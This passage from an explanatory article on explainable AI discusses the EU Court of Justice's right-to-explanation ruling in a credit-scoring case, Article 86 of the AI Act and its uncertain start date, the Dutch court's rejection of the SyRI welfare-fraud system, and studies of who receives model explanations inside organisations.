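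An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but CK could not get the ruling enforced. A second court, in Vienna, then appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell her. The expert said the agency should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said that, to let her check this information, the agency should supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

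The Court of Justice held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

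That suggestion comes close to a counterfactual explanation. A bank can check such an explanation by running its model on altered applications, but can't safely derive one from Shapley values. The ruling also separates the needs of applicants from those of auditors, who would want the formula that the Court considered unsuitable as an explanation for CK.

The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list as the minimum information CK should receive to check this. She had reason to doubt the agency's account because it described her credit as good when she had just been refused for bad credit. A false account consistent with the refusal would have been much harder to detect.

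The judgment does more to limit secrecy. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court can therefore compare the explanation with the real procedure even if the applicant can't. The Court also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. The judgment came more than five years after CK first won in court, and her case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

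Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides another right when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The article applies even if a loan officer made the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and also those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Article 86 excludes systems that help run critical infrastructure and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

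It is less certain whether people can use this right yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, a date that a July 2026 amendment left unchanged, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. But the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules on which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation before December 2027, though an applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit scoring by name. Until a court settles the point, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

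### A welfare-fraud system that a Dutch court stopped

Governments also use models to assess people, who usually can't switch to another provider. The Dutch government's SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked public bodies' records on matters such as work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts, then flagged people for possible fraud investigation. The authorities used it in selected, mainly poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups sued, and on February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

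The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI did not use deep learning, but the judges could not check this. If the model was a simple decision tree, as the government suggested, SyRI was a black box only because it was kept secret, much like COMPAS. In that case, the government could have explained the model by publishing the tree, without any post-hoc method.

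The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that a government may use new technology to pursue it, but objected that the law lacked safeguards to match such a large intrusion. The legislation did not disclose which facts could raise a person's risk or how the model worked, and it did not require officials to tell people that they had been flagged. Without that information, people could not defend themselves, and outsiders could not check whether the system discriminated against poor people or immigrants. The judges also criticised the lack of a thorough independent review before each project. Opacity was only part of the case, since they were also concerned about how much data the government was linking.

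### Who reads explanations inside organisations

Outside these legal duties, explanations seem to reach the people who build models more often than the people affected by them. Bhatt and colleagues studied this in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) through two sets of interviews. In one set, Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation tools, led about 20 interviews with data scientists in technology and finance who did not yet use explanations. The other set, the core of the study, covered organisations' experience of using explanations, including who received them and how the organisations evaluated them. About a third of those interviewees worked for non-profits and the rest for companies.

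Bhatt and colleagues found that most of the explanations in use went to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug their models, and few went to the people the models affected. This makes sense for a company, because an engineer can test a suspicious explanation by rerunning the model and discard it if it is wrong. The interviewees did not come from a random sample of organisations, so the study can't show what share of explanations reaches the public.

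More recent interviews suggest that practice has broadened. *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) reports that developers now use explanations both to debug models and to increase users' trust. But the "end-users" in its main example are programmers whom an AI tool warns about security flaws in code. The tool's reasons help them separate real flaws from false alarms, and they can check the code themselves. Their position is closer to that of the loan officer who uses a model's output than to that of the applicant it assesses.

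Researchers have rarely measured what explanations do for the people a decision concerns, and the Nuffield Foundation found no such studies for AI in UK legal matters. American lenders' refusal letters would be a good place to start. Lenders could randomly assign applicants different kinds of explanation, then count how many found an error in their file and how many later got a loan and repaid it. Colorado's banks will soon have to accept corrections from customers, so counting the refusals they reverse as a result would be a useful first measure.
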